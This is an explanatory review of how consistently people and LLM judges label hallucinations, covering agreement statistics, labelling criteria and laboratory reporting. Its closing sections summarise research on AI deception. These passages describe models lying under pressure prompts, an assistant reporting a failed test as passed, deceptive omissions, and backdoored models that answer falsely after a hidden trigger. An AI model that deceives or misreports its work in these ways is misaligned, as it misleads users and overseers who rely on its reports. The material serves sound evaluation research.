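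Practice may affect agreement more than tools do. In a later round, unaided workers from the same pool judged 82.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. If their mistakes were independent, that improvement would raise agreement between two workers from about 63% of sentences to 71%. Showing workers the evidence no longer helped, and showing them verdicts with reasoning and confidence scores made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, though less accurate workers may also have left the pool between rounds.

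### Which agreement figures get published

If procedures affect agreement this much, readers need to know which one produced a published value, but they often cannot find out. Of the 64 human evaluations in the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues, only 22 described any steps to ensure quality. Seven mentioned a pilot study, three mentioned training the raters, and six gave the raters examples.

The survey sorted the reported agreement into broad bands, using common thresholds.

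| Agreement reported | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| High | 20 |
| Medium | 15 |
| Low | 2 |
| None | 27 |

Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that peer review discourages teams from reporting low agreement. The survey can't test this because it covers only what the papers disclosed. Of the 27 evaluations without an agreement figure, eight used a single rater or did not give the number of raters, so agreement may have been impossible to calculate. Among the published figures, 5% are low. That share would rise to 38% (21 of 56) if the other 19 evaluations had all found low agreement, and would stay at about 5% if their results resembled the published ones.

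The survey's own counts fit the suspicion, since 44 evaluations named an agreement measure but only 37 reported a level of agreement. Seven teams may have calculated a figure and left it out, or the surveyors may have counted the two things differently. The surveyors did not test their own agreement. One of them read each paper, and two later rechecked the entries.

There are more innocent explanations for the shortage of low agreement figures. A team that finds poor agreement in a pilot study may rewrite the guidelines and report only the final round, which is appropriate if the new guidelines produced the labels. Other teams may not think to measure agreement. In a survey of earlier work on long summaries, Krishna and colleagues found that only 12 of 33 papers with several raters per summary reported agreement.

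Selective reporting would distort the record even if every published figure were correct. Suppose many teams use a procedure with a true κ of 0.5, but their results are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 because their samples are small. If the teams publish only the results above 0.5, the published average will be 0.6. A new team that gets 0.5 with the same procedure may then wrongly blame its raters or guidelines for the lower figure.

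The same pressure could affect comparisons between procedures. Tang's, Krishna's and Liu's groups each found higher agreement with the method they recommend, and a team whose new method failed would have less reason to publish. Schmidtová and colleagues ask authors to report agreement and the steps they took to ensure quality, and ask reviewers not to reject careful work because agreement is low. Individual labels would let other researchers calculate the missing figures, but only 20 of the surveyed papers released any annotation data.

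## Do automated judges apply the same label as human raters?

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers who test hallucination detectors usually have a program label the answers. Some use an LLM judge, and others use a score that measures how closely an answer resembles a known correct one. A program's labels can differ from human ones because it makes mistakes or because it applies a different criterion, and a more capable judge fixes only the mistakes.

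### Supported by the reference, or true?

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues) tests how much the criterion matters. It uses 300 questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One person, who could search the web, labelled all the answers for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed on 271 (κ = 0.808). Agreement was lower on TruthfulQA (κ = 0.69).

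Each question has one or more short reference answers, such as "Melbourne" for the city that the River Yarra flows through. A judge can use the reference in two ways. Let R be the reference and c a claim in the answer being judged. R ⊨ c means R provides enough evidence for c, R ⊭ c means it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c means R contradicts c.

- Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer is a hallucination if R ⊭ c for at least one claim.
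- Under *factual correctness*, an answer is a hallucination if, for at least one claim, R ⊨ ¬c or c is a specific, checkable detail that is false.

| Answer to the Yarra question | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne. | Fine | Fine |
| Sydney. | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Melbourne, founded in 1935. | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria. | Hallucination | Fine |

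The criteria give different results in the last row, where a correct answer includes a true detail that is missing from the reference. Read strictly, the formulas also give different results for remarks too vague to check, such as "Melbourne, a lovely city". "Faithfulness" is a slightly misleading name here because the model that wrote the answer was not given the reference, so its answer could not be expected to follow it.

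### One change to the prompt

Valjakka and colleagues then had seven language models judge the 900 answers. A faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and ruled out outside knowledge. A correctness prompt asked whether the answer was factually correct, and specified that true details missing from the reference are not hallucinations. The table compares four of these judges, and a program that tests textual entailment, with the first person's labels. That person accepted 499 answers and labeled the other 401 hallucinations. A false alarm is an answer that the person accepted and the judge flagged, and a miss is the reverse. The κ ranges cover the three models that wrote the answers, and arrows show the change from the faithfulness prompt to the correctness prompt.

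| Judge | κ, faithfulness prompt | κ, correctness prompt | False alarms (of 499) | Misses (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |
| Strict entailment model | 0.03–0.05 | – | 468 | 6 |

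With the faithfulness prompt, 99% of GPT-5.4's errors were false alarms. It flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the human rater had accepted. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human rater nearly as closely as the two human raters agreed with each other on answers from two of the three models.

Claude Opus 4.7 changed little because it accepted most true additions under either prompt. This does not make it the better judge, since the faithfulness prompt called for flagging such additions and GPT-5.4 may have followed the instructions more literally. Valjakka and colleagues did not investigate the cause, and they had no human labels for reference faithfulness to show which judge applied it better.

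Llama-3-8B had the opposite problem. The correctness prompt removed most of its false alarms but more than doubled its misses, possibly because a small model has too little factual knowledge to detect false details. All seven judges had passed a test of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, so passing such a test doesn't guarantee that a judge will apply the rule well to real answers.

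The entailment model flagged almost everything, because a one-word reference such as "Melbourne" hardly implies a full sentence about a river or any further details. When the researchers chose the most favourable cut-off after seeing the results, the model's κ rose to between 0.22 and 0.40.

ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order, erred differently. It missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations and raised 63 false alarms. Its best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, whereas several earlier studies of hallucination detectors used 0.3 or 0.5. Cut-offs that high would probably flag many correct answers here, because the answers are long and share only a small fraction of their words with a short reference. The earlier studies may have had shorter answers.

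### Was it the criterion or the length of the prompt?

The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have improved the labels by itself. To separate the two effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short correctness prompt and a faithfulness prompt with a decision tree. GPT-5-mini then judged all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

| κ with the human labels | Short prompt | Decision tree |
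|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness raised κ by 0.31 with short prompts and by 0.43 with decision trees. Adding a decision tree made little difference under factual correctness and lowered κ under faithfulness. The tree may have lowered κ by helping the judge apply reference faithfulness more strictly, and so flag more of the true additions that the person had accepted.

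A second test removed the additions. The researchers took 140 answers that both people had accepted and had another model delete everything except the core answer, without rewriting anything. People checked the shortened versions and rejected two. The remaining 138 answers shrank from an average of 48 words to 16. Using the short faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the originals but only 32 of the shortened versions. Forty-five answers changed from flagged to accepted, and four changed the other way.

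So the additions caused many, but not all, of the false alarms. The test also can't show that every deleted detail was true. One accepted answer about Greek and Roman statues describes a painting technique called "flesh-toning", which two people could easily have let through without checking.

The study covers only short English questions and three small answering models. The main comparison relies on one rater's labels, and nobody recorded how often that rater searched the web. Answer length may limit the results most. The three best judges disagreed with the rater on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, and chat assistants often write much longer answers than these. On the 258 answers cut off by the length limit, κ between GPT-5.4 and the rater was 0.56, compared with 0.79 on complete answers. Agreement between the two human raters fell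 less, from 0.83 to 0.75.

Other validation studies have found high agreement on easier material. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini matched the human labels that come with TruthfulQA on 95.3% of 1,853 samples. The paper limits this figure to that test, which is justified because the same judge reached a κ of only 0.48 to 0.66 when it used the correctness prompt on new answers to TruthfulQA questions in Valjakka's study. *CrossHallu* (2026), a study of hallucination signals across languages, reports a κ of 0.82 between GPT-4o and people on 180 items. In that study, the judge had instructions to compare facts rather than wording and not to penalize uncertainty, and the people also judged content rather than style.

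### True and false additions in summaries

Summaries are often meant to be judged on faithfulness, because the system has a source to follow. Early automated judges did badly even on this criterion. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate the FRANK summaries for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated at only 0.09 with the human labels, after controlling for differences between systems and datasets.

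Newer judges do much better. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), one person labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B, an open model, disagreed with that person on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. With only one human rater, it is unclear how much of this disagreement comes from errors by the judges.

Judging support and truth separately is a harder task. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built a test of it by adding short descriptions to summaries that people had labelled as correct. In one summary, "Belfast" became "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but missing from the article, and in another version it became "Belfast, a city in America". The test has 1,336 summaries: 501 with a true addition, 410 with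 a false one and 425 with none. The judge had to decide whether each summary was faithful to the article and whether it was factual.

| GPT-4o's accuracy | True addition | False addition | No addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 41% | 95% | 51% |
| Prompt with three examples | 47% | 89% | 48% |
| Prompt to think step by step | 22% | 94% | 73% |

Random guessing scored about 32%. GPT-4o labelled almost all false additions correctly but got most of the true ones wrong, and it did worst on the true ones when prompted to reason step by step. Qi and colleagues read 30 of its errors on true additions under that prompt. In 19, GPT-4o reported no hallucination because it relied on its own knowledge or treated the addition as coming from the article. In nine, it labelled the true addition false for lack of evidence. In the remaining two, its verdict did not match its reasoning. For example,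 one summary described Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom". GPT-4o described the phrase as "factual but irrelevant" to the study in the article, then marked the summary as faithful. Letting it retrieve evidence from the article and a knowledge base raised accuracy on true additions only to 44–48%.

GPT-4o often accepted true additions as faithful when they were labeled unfaithful. GPT-5.4 made the opposite error in Valjakka's study, where it treated true additions that human raters had accepted as hallucinations.

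Human raters might side with GPT-4o in some cases. Qi and colleagues assigned the labels based on how they built the summaries, and nobody measured whether people would call "a city of the United Kingdom" unsupported in an article about a crime in Belfast. Many would consider that common knowledge. The false descriptions were also easy to spot, because the researchers picked them at random from unrelated entries. GPT-4o is an old model, so its accuracy is weak evidence about current judges, but newer models can still confuse whether a statement is true with whether the article supports it.

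Some prompts make the confusion more likely. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, the judge checks each claim against "the provided context and general knowledge". The share of supported claims is the "faithfulness" score, but the formula for that score defines support by the context alone. A true claim that isn't in the context could therefore pass or fail, depending on whether the judge accepts general knowledge as support.

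### Judges that assign error types

Automated judges tend to agree with human raters more on whether something is a hallucination than on what kind it is, as human raters do with each other. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of hallucinations in computer code, compares an LLM judge's labels with human labels on 138 responses. They agreed on the outcome, such as a hallucination or a refusal, in 94% of cases (κ = 0.91). Among the 42 responses that both labelled hallucinations, they agreed on the type of behaviour in only 67%. With so few responses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%, so the paper describes its results by behaviour as "indicative rather than exact".

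Even the 94% may be too high, because the researchers revised their labels after re-examining every case where they had disagreed with the judge, but none where they had agreed.

Automated judges and human raters agree more easily on some types of hallucination than on others. In the same study, the researchers and the judge agreed in 29 of 30 responses on how the hallucination appeared in the code. *Beyond Final Answers* also found large differences between types.

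*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. People matched all 200 of its labels when the only choice was between "refusal" and "hallucination", a difference that is easy to see from the answer alone. When they sorted answers into three grades of plausibility, agreement was 85.8%, with a κ of 0.74. Merging the two lower grades raised agreement by only 0.9 percentage points, so nearly all the disagreements were about whether an answer belonged in the top grade.

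### When a judge and a person disagree

When an automated judge and a human rater disagree, the judge is sometimes right, though researchers often treat the human label as correct. SAFE, a fact-checking system that Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to split a long answer into claims and check each one with Google searches. On about 16,000 claims, it gave the same label as human raters 72% of the time. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. The human raters had worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the wider web, so some of the disagreements may have come from different evidence rather than careless rating.

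*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had people re-examine summaries where either of two automated judges, GPT or Gemini, disagreed with the original label. The reviewers decided that 83% of the disputed summaries from the CNN and Daily Mail part of Wang's dataset contained a hallucination, as did 73% of those from SummEval. The judges' measured accuracy rose when these verdicts replaced the original labels. But the study kept the original label wherever both judges agreed with it, so any mistakes they shared with the original raters remained in the new labels.

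A judge may also disagree with a human rater because it applies a label more strictly. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two people who had labelled mostly different claims. The judges agreed with one person on 90–95% of claims and with the other on 80–90%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second person had accepted, and the researchers think it applied their "overstated" label more strictly to borderline cases. A study with only one of these people would have found noticeably higher or lower agreement, although part of the gap may come from the different claims.

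### Why agreement among judges is not enough

Researchers without human labels sometimes check one program against another. *FactAlign* (2024), a method for training models to write more accurate long answers, follows SAFE's procedure but searches Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, and its counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. The two programs therefore give similar totals, but they may not flag the same claims, and people may not agree with either.

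Perfect agreement between automated judges would not show that they apply the intended criterion. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers contain a false claim that the reference does not support. The other 60 are correct, but 30 of them add a true detail that is missing from the reference. Two judges that assess faithfulness to the reference without error will flag the same 70 answers, so κ between them is 1. A person who assesses factual correctness without error will flag only the 40 false answers, so each judge's κ with that person is 0.44. Adding more judges of the same kind and taking a majority vote would not change the labels.

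Something similar happened with Mistral-7B's answers in Valjakka's study. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers and the entailment model flagged 289, so the two gave the same label to at least 286 answers, or 95%. Yet each had a κ below 0.05 with the human labels. Part of the agreement between the two judges is due to chance, since both flagged nearly everything, but a paper that reported only raw agreement could present the 95% as validation.

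Automated judges that use the same criterion as people can also make the same mistakes as one another. Under the correctness criterion, the average κ was 0.78 among the OpenAI and Anthropic judges and about 0.71 between those judges and the human rater. The 0.78 may be slightly inflated, because the group appears to include GPT-5-mini twice, with similar prompts.

Valjakka and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state their criterion and check the judge against a small set of answers that humans have labeled using that criterion. The set also needs enough answers whose label depends on the criterion. If it contained only the first three kinds of answer to the Yarra question, a faithfulness judge and a correctness judge would both get a perfect score.

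### What laboratories report

AI companies publish hallucination rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, but readers often cannot tell how well the labels behind those rates match human labels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It measures how often a new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the reported one. The second measure has a clearer criterion because the labeller knows which error to look for. The card's hallucination section does not identify who or what labels the errors, and it gives no figure for agreement with human raters.

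Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*) that the card provides "barely any details" on the test and omits the number of items. Forlini also found that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and how the test is run. A change of about two points fits that explanation, but it cuts this rate by about half.

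Labelling errors matter a great deal when the rate is this low. If a model's true rate were about 1.2%, a grader that caught every real error but also flagged 3% of correct answers would report a rate of 4.2%. Around 70% of the answers it flagged would be correct.

OpenAI did report how often an earlier grader agreed with people: on 75% of claims, according to the 2025 system card for GPT-5. OpenAI also reported that, where they disagreed, the grader tended to identify more real errors. As with the similar percentage for FAVABench, κ could be much lower. A reader would also need to know how often two people agreed on the same claims to tell whether the disagreement came from the grader or from the difficulty of the claims.

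## Can raters tell a hallucination from an admitted guess or a lie?

Most category schemes compare a statement with a source, with the world or, in HalluLens, with the model's training data. Some definitions also require that the model stated the claim confidently, lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, or did not mean to mislead. A rater can see doubt in the wording of an answer, but usually cannot see the model's knowledge or intent.

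### Wrong answers that admit doubt

Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that the usual taxonomies leave out how readers respond to errors. These taxonomies give the same label to a hedged false claim, which a reader may discount, and a confident one, which the reader may act on.

In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) used a dataset of 827 Arabic questions, each with answers from 17 models. They classed a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, but only as an "error" if the model expressed uncertainty. Cautious answers and "I don't know" therefore counted as "no hallucination", but an answer that included a phrase such as "many people believe" counted as a hallucination.

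*Halluscoring 2026* describes a competition for hallucination detectors based partly on this dataset. It reports κ values of 0.94 to 0.98, one for each model, between two raters who applied these rules. These values are among the highest for any hallucination label, but they appear to cover only the final yes-or-no label. The raters also distinguished factual hallucinations from misreadings of the question and marked wrong details in otherwise correct answers, but there is no separate κ for either task. Hedged wrong answers and correct answers both count as "not hallucinated", so the raters could agree on the label without agreeing that a hedged answer was wrong.

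The κ values also don't measure how well the raters recognized hedges. With 827 answers per model, a κ of 0.94 means that the raters disagreed on at most about 25. If a model gave only 25 hedged wrong answers, the raters could have disagreed on every one and still reached 0.94. The published results give each model's hallucination rate but not its number of hedged errors. That number may be small because the prompt asked for brief answers without extra details, and an answer of just "1945" counts as confident because it expresses no doubt.

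The material also made agreement easier. Alansari and Luqman removed questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers in reliable sources, and attached a verified reference to each one they kept. The answers were short, averaging 5 to 25 words depending on the model. The competition's other dataset, HalluTruthQA, also has verified references, but its published guidelines make no exception for doubt. Its raters still reached a κ of 0.92 on the yes-or-no label, 0.86 on broad types of hallucination and 0.80 on finer types. The references and clear questions therefore probably explain more of the high agreement than the rule about doubt does.

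The same answer can get opposite labels under the two sets of guidelines. One question is what year the Syrian poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, but he graduated from the University of Damascus, with a law degree, in 1945. Only the first answer in the table comes from the dataset.

| Answer | HalluScore | HalluTruthQA |
|---|---|---|
| In 1945. | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| I'm not sure, but maybe in 1945. | No hallucination | Probably hallucination |
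| Many people believe it was in 1945. | Hallucination | Probably hallucination |
| In 1945, but from Damascus, with a degree in medicine. | No hallucination, with "medicine" marked as wrong | Hallucination |

The competition's training data for detectors combined both datasets. In one part, the winning detector scored 94 on development data that mixed the two, but 77 on test data from HalluScore alone, on a scale where guessing scores 50. The organizers attribute such drops to harder questions. The conflicting rules may have contributed, because a detector that learned HalluTruthQA's rule would sometimes be wrong under HalluScore's.

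In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim and colleagues classified 91 papers from five major conferences by how they define hallucination. They found that 35% define it as a confident or plausible error, 40% count any factual error, 21% count output that is unfaithful to a source, and 4% count inconsistent output. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should keep hallucination separate from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

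The classification may also be unreliable. It puts HalluLens under "any factual error", although that benchmark explicitly separates hallucination from factual error. The paper also gives no figure for how consistently people could sort the 91 definitions.

### Wrong in every wording, or only in this one

Besides rewording each question to test what a model can recall, Kim and colleagues vary the instructions and the amount of randomness in the model's output. If the original answer was not correct, the question gets one of three labels:

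- **Semantic illusion:** at least one variation produces the correct answer.
- **Confabulation:** every variation produces a wrong answer, and none expresses doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variation produces the correct answer, but at least one expresses doubt.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. In a confabulation, by contrast, the model may never have learned the fact, or learned it too weakly to retrieve it.

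The distinction helps predict which remedies will work. Methods that use a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

The labels become fairly stable after about ten rewordings, when κ reaches roughly 0.8. This κ measures how well labels based on ten rewordings match labels based on the full pool of 30, not how well people agree with each other. The ten rewordings come from that pool, so the two sets of labels are partly based on the same evidence.

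Some instability remains because correct answers can be rare. For a typical semantic illusion, the Llama model in the study answered only 13% of the rewordings correctly. If it has a 13% chance of answering each rewording correctly, it will miss ten in a row about a quarter of the time, and its error will look like a confabulation. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the model lacks accessible knowledge.

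Lucky guesses cause the opposite mistake. A model that picks at random among four plausible answers has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, and the question would then be classified as a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings did not reveal the answer, but the model could still have guessed it.

The labels also describe a model's whole set of answers to a question, so they may not fit the one answer a rater sees. Suppose a model confidently gives a wrong date, repeats it for nine rewordings of the question and says "I don't know" to the tenth. Under the formal definition, this counts as expressed uncertainty, not a hallucination. If the model's original answer is "I don't know" and it gives the right date for one rewording, the question counts as a semantic illusion, which is a type of hallucination.

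The instructions given to a model also affect how its wrong answers are classified. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% of the wrongly answered questions to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The share that counted as hallucinations therefore fell from 98% to 68%, although the instruction added nothing to the models' knowledge.

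People could probably apply these labels consistently if they saw all the answers, since they would mostly be comparing short phrases with a reference. The study gives no figure for this.

### Mistakes and lies

A model may also give a false answer when it could give the true one, because its instructions or goals favour the false one. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. They leave open whether models have beliefs in the human sense, and use "belief" to mean the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie.

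The test first gives a model a "pressure prompt", which supplies a reason to make a false claim, for example in a press statement. The researchers then ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. A language model extracts the position taken in each answer, and a program compares the positions. If the neutral answers conflict, the tested model has "no belief" and cannot be lying.

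One item is about whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The table shows how the test would treat four pairs of answers.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Factuality of the answer under pressure | Result in MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | True | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | False | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | False | Honest, but inaccurate |
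| Not above 5% | Above 5% | True | Lie |

The second and third rows have the same answer under pressure and the same factuality label, but only the second is a lie. A factuality label on one answer therefore cannot show whether the model was mistaken or deceptive. The fourth row shows that even a true statement can be a lie by this definition.

The difference also affects comparisons between models. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A benchmark that only checked facts under neutral conditions would have favoured the larger models and missed their tendency to be less honest.

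Ren and colleagues built intent into the prompts by choosing situations in which a false statement could plausibly deceive someone, and did not check it separately. But a model's answer can change with the wording alone, as the semantic illusions show, so some apparent lies may be errors triggered by the pressure prompt. Testing the same prompt without the incentive would help to distinguish lies from these errors.

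*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also relies on the prompt to separate hallucinations from lies. It counts an untrue answer to an ordinary question as a hallucination. An untrue answer counts as a lie if the model knows the truth and the prompt gives it a reason to mislead. Identical answers can therefore get different labels if the prompts differ.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes to be false, and avoids the question of intent. Raters can identify some of these from the transcript alone. If a log shows that a software test failed and the assistant then reports that it passed, a rater can see that the assistant had the correct information. In other cases, whether a statement is a knowing falsehood depends on what the model learned in training. The paper makes an allowance for well-known facts, since almost any model will have learned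 them. Raters can therefore assume that a model knows the capital of France, but they can't assume that it knows an obscure date.

### Do people agree on what is deceptive?

No one appears to have published a figure for how often two people agree on whether a false statement was a lie or an honest mistake. The available figures cover related labels, and the raters usually had more information than a single answer.

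Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, had two specialists in LLM deception label 600 outputs from DeepSeek-R1 as deceptive or not. Each output contained a written "thought" and a response to the user. The specialists' agreement (κ) was 0.87 for the thoughts and 0.84 for the responses. About 40% of the thoughts were deceptive, so a κ of 0.87 means the specialists gave the same label to roughly 94% of all the thoughts.

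These raters knew which facts the model had been given, so they rarely had to separate deception from a gap in knowledge. In one scenario, a model has to promote a college that has low enrolment and no elite partnerships. Its response emphasizes mentoring and doesn't mention the lack of partnerships. Ignorance cannot explain the omission because the facts were in the prompt. Cai and colleagues call intent "unobservable" and focus on how a response handles the facts. By that standard, a response can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true.

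*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, has a label, "active deception", that comes closer to separating lies from mistakes. It applies when the model recognizes that a task is impossible or that its requirements conflict, but still gives a misleading final answer. A model that never noticed the problem would have made an honest mistake. Two researchers agreed on 92% of these labels before a third settled their disagreements. That would give a κ of 0.84 if half the responses were deceptive, but only 0.56 if one in ten were. Raters can recognize active deception only if the model writes that it has noticed the problem, because otherwise its answer looks like a mistake.

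In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), raters had a simpler task. Models sent a message about which of two actions they would take or had taken, and then chose an action. A person and a language model labelled only which action each message announced, with a κ of 0.90, and the researchers then checked whether it matched the action taken. A second person labelled the 846 of 12,960 messages on which the first two raters disagreed, and agreed with the first person on 611 (72%). These were the hardest messages, so 72% is not a fair estimate of how often two people would agree overall. A mismatch does not prove deception, since the model may have settled on a different action after sending the message.

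A model's confidence in its own answer is another kind of evidence. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, had models rate how likely their answers were to be correct. Low ratings distinguished deceptive answers from others with a score of up to 0.99 (0.5 is chance) when the prompt requested a falsehood and 0.89 when it did not. Another language model read the reasoning and the answer and labeled each answer deceptive or not, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model. The method failed for some models trained to answer falsely after a hidden trigger, because they rated those false answers as likely to be correct.

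Users' impressions of whether an answer seems deceptive do not measure agreement between raters. In a study by Müller and colleagues, 193 people tried to provoke hallucinations in chatbots and then rated them. On a scale from −1 to +1, they gave factual accuracy 0.34 and non-deceptive presentation only 0.09. The reported α of 0.87 is Cronbach's α, which measures how closely the items on a questionnaire vary together, not Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement between raters. The participants wrote their own prompts, so the study did not test whether different people would judge the same answer alike.

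Raters' judgments may also depend on how much of a conversation they see. In *LH-Deception* (2025), which simulates long interactions, a language model that read the full history found more frequent and more severe deception than one that judged a single step. Across 155 rounds, agreement between the full-history judge and expert labels was κ = 0.73. This does not show how often the experts would have agreed with one another, or what they would have decided from a single message.
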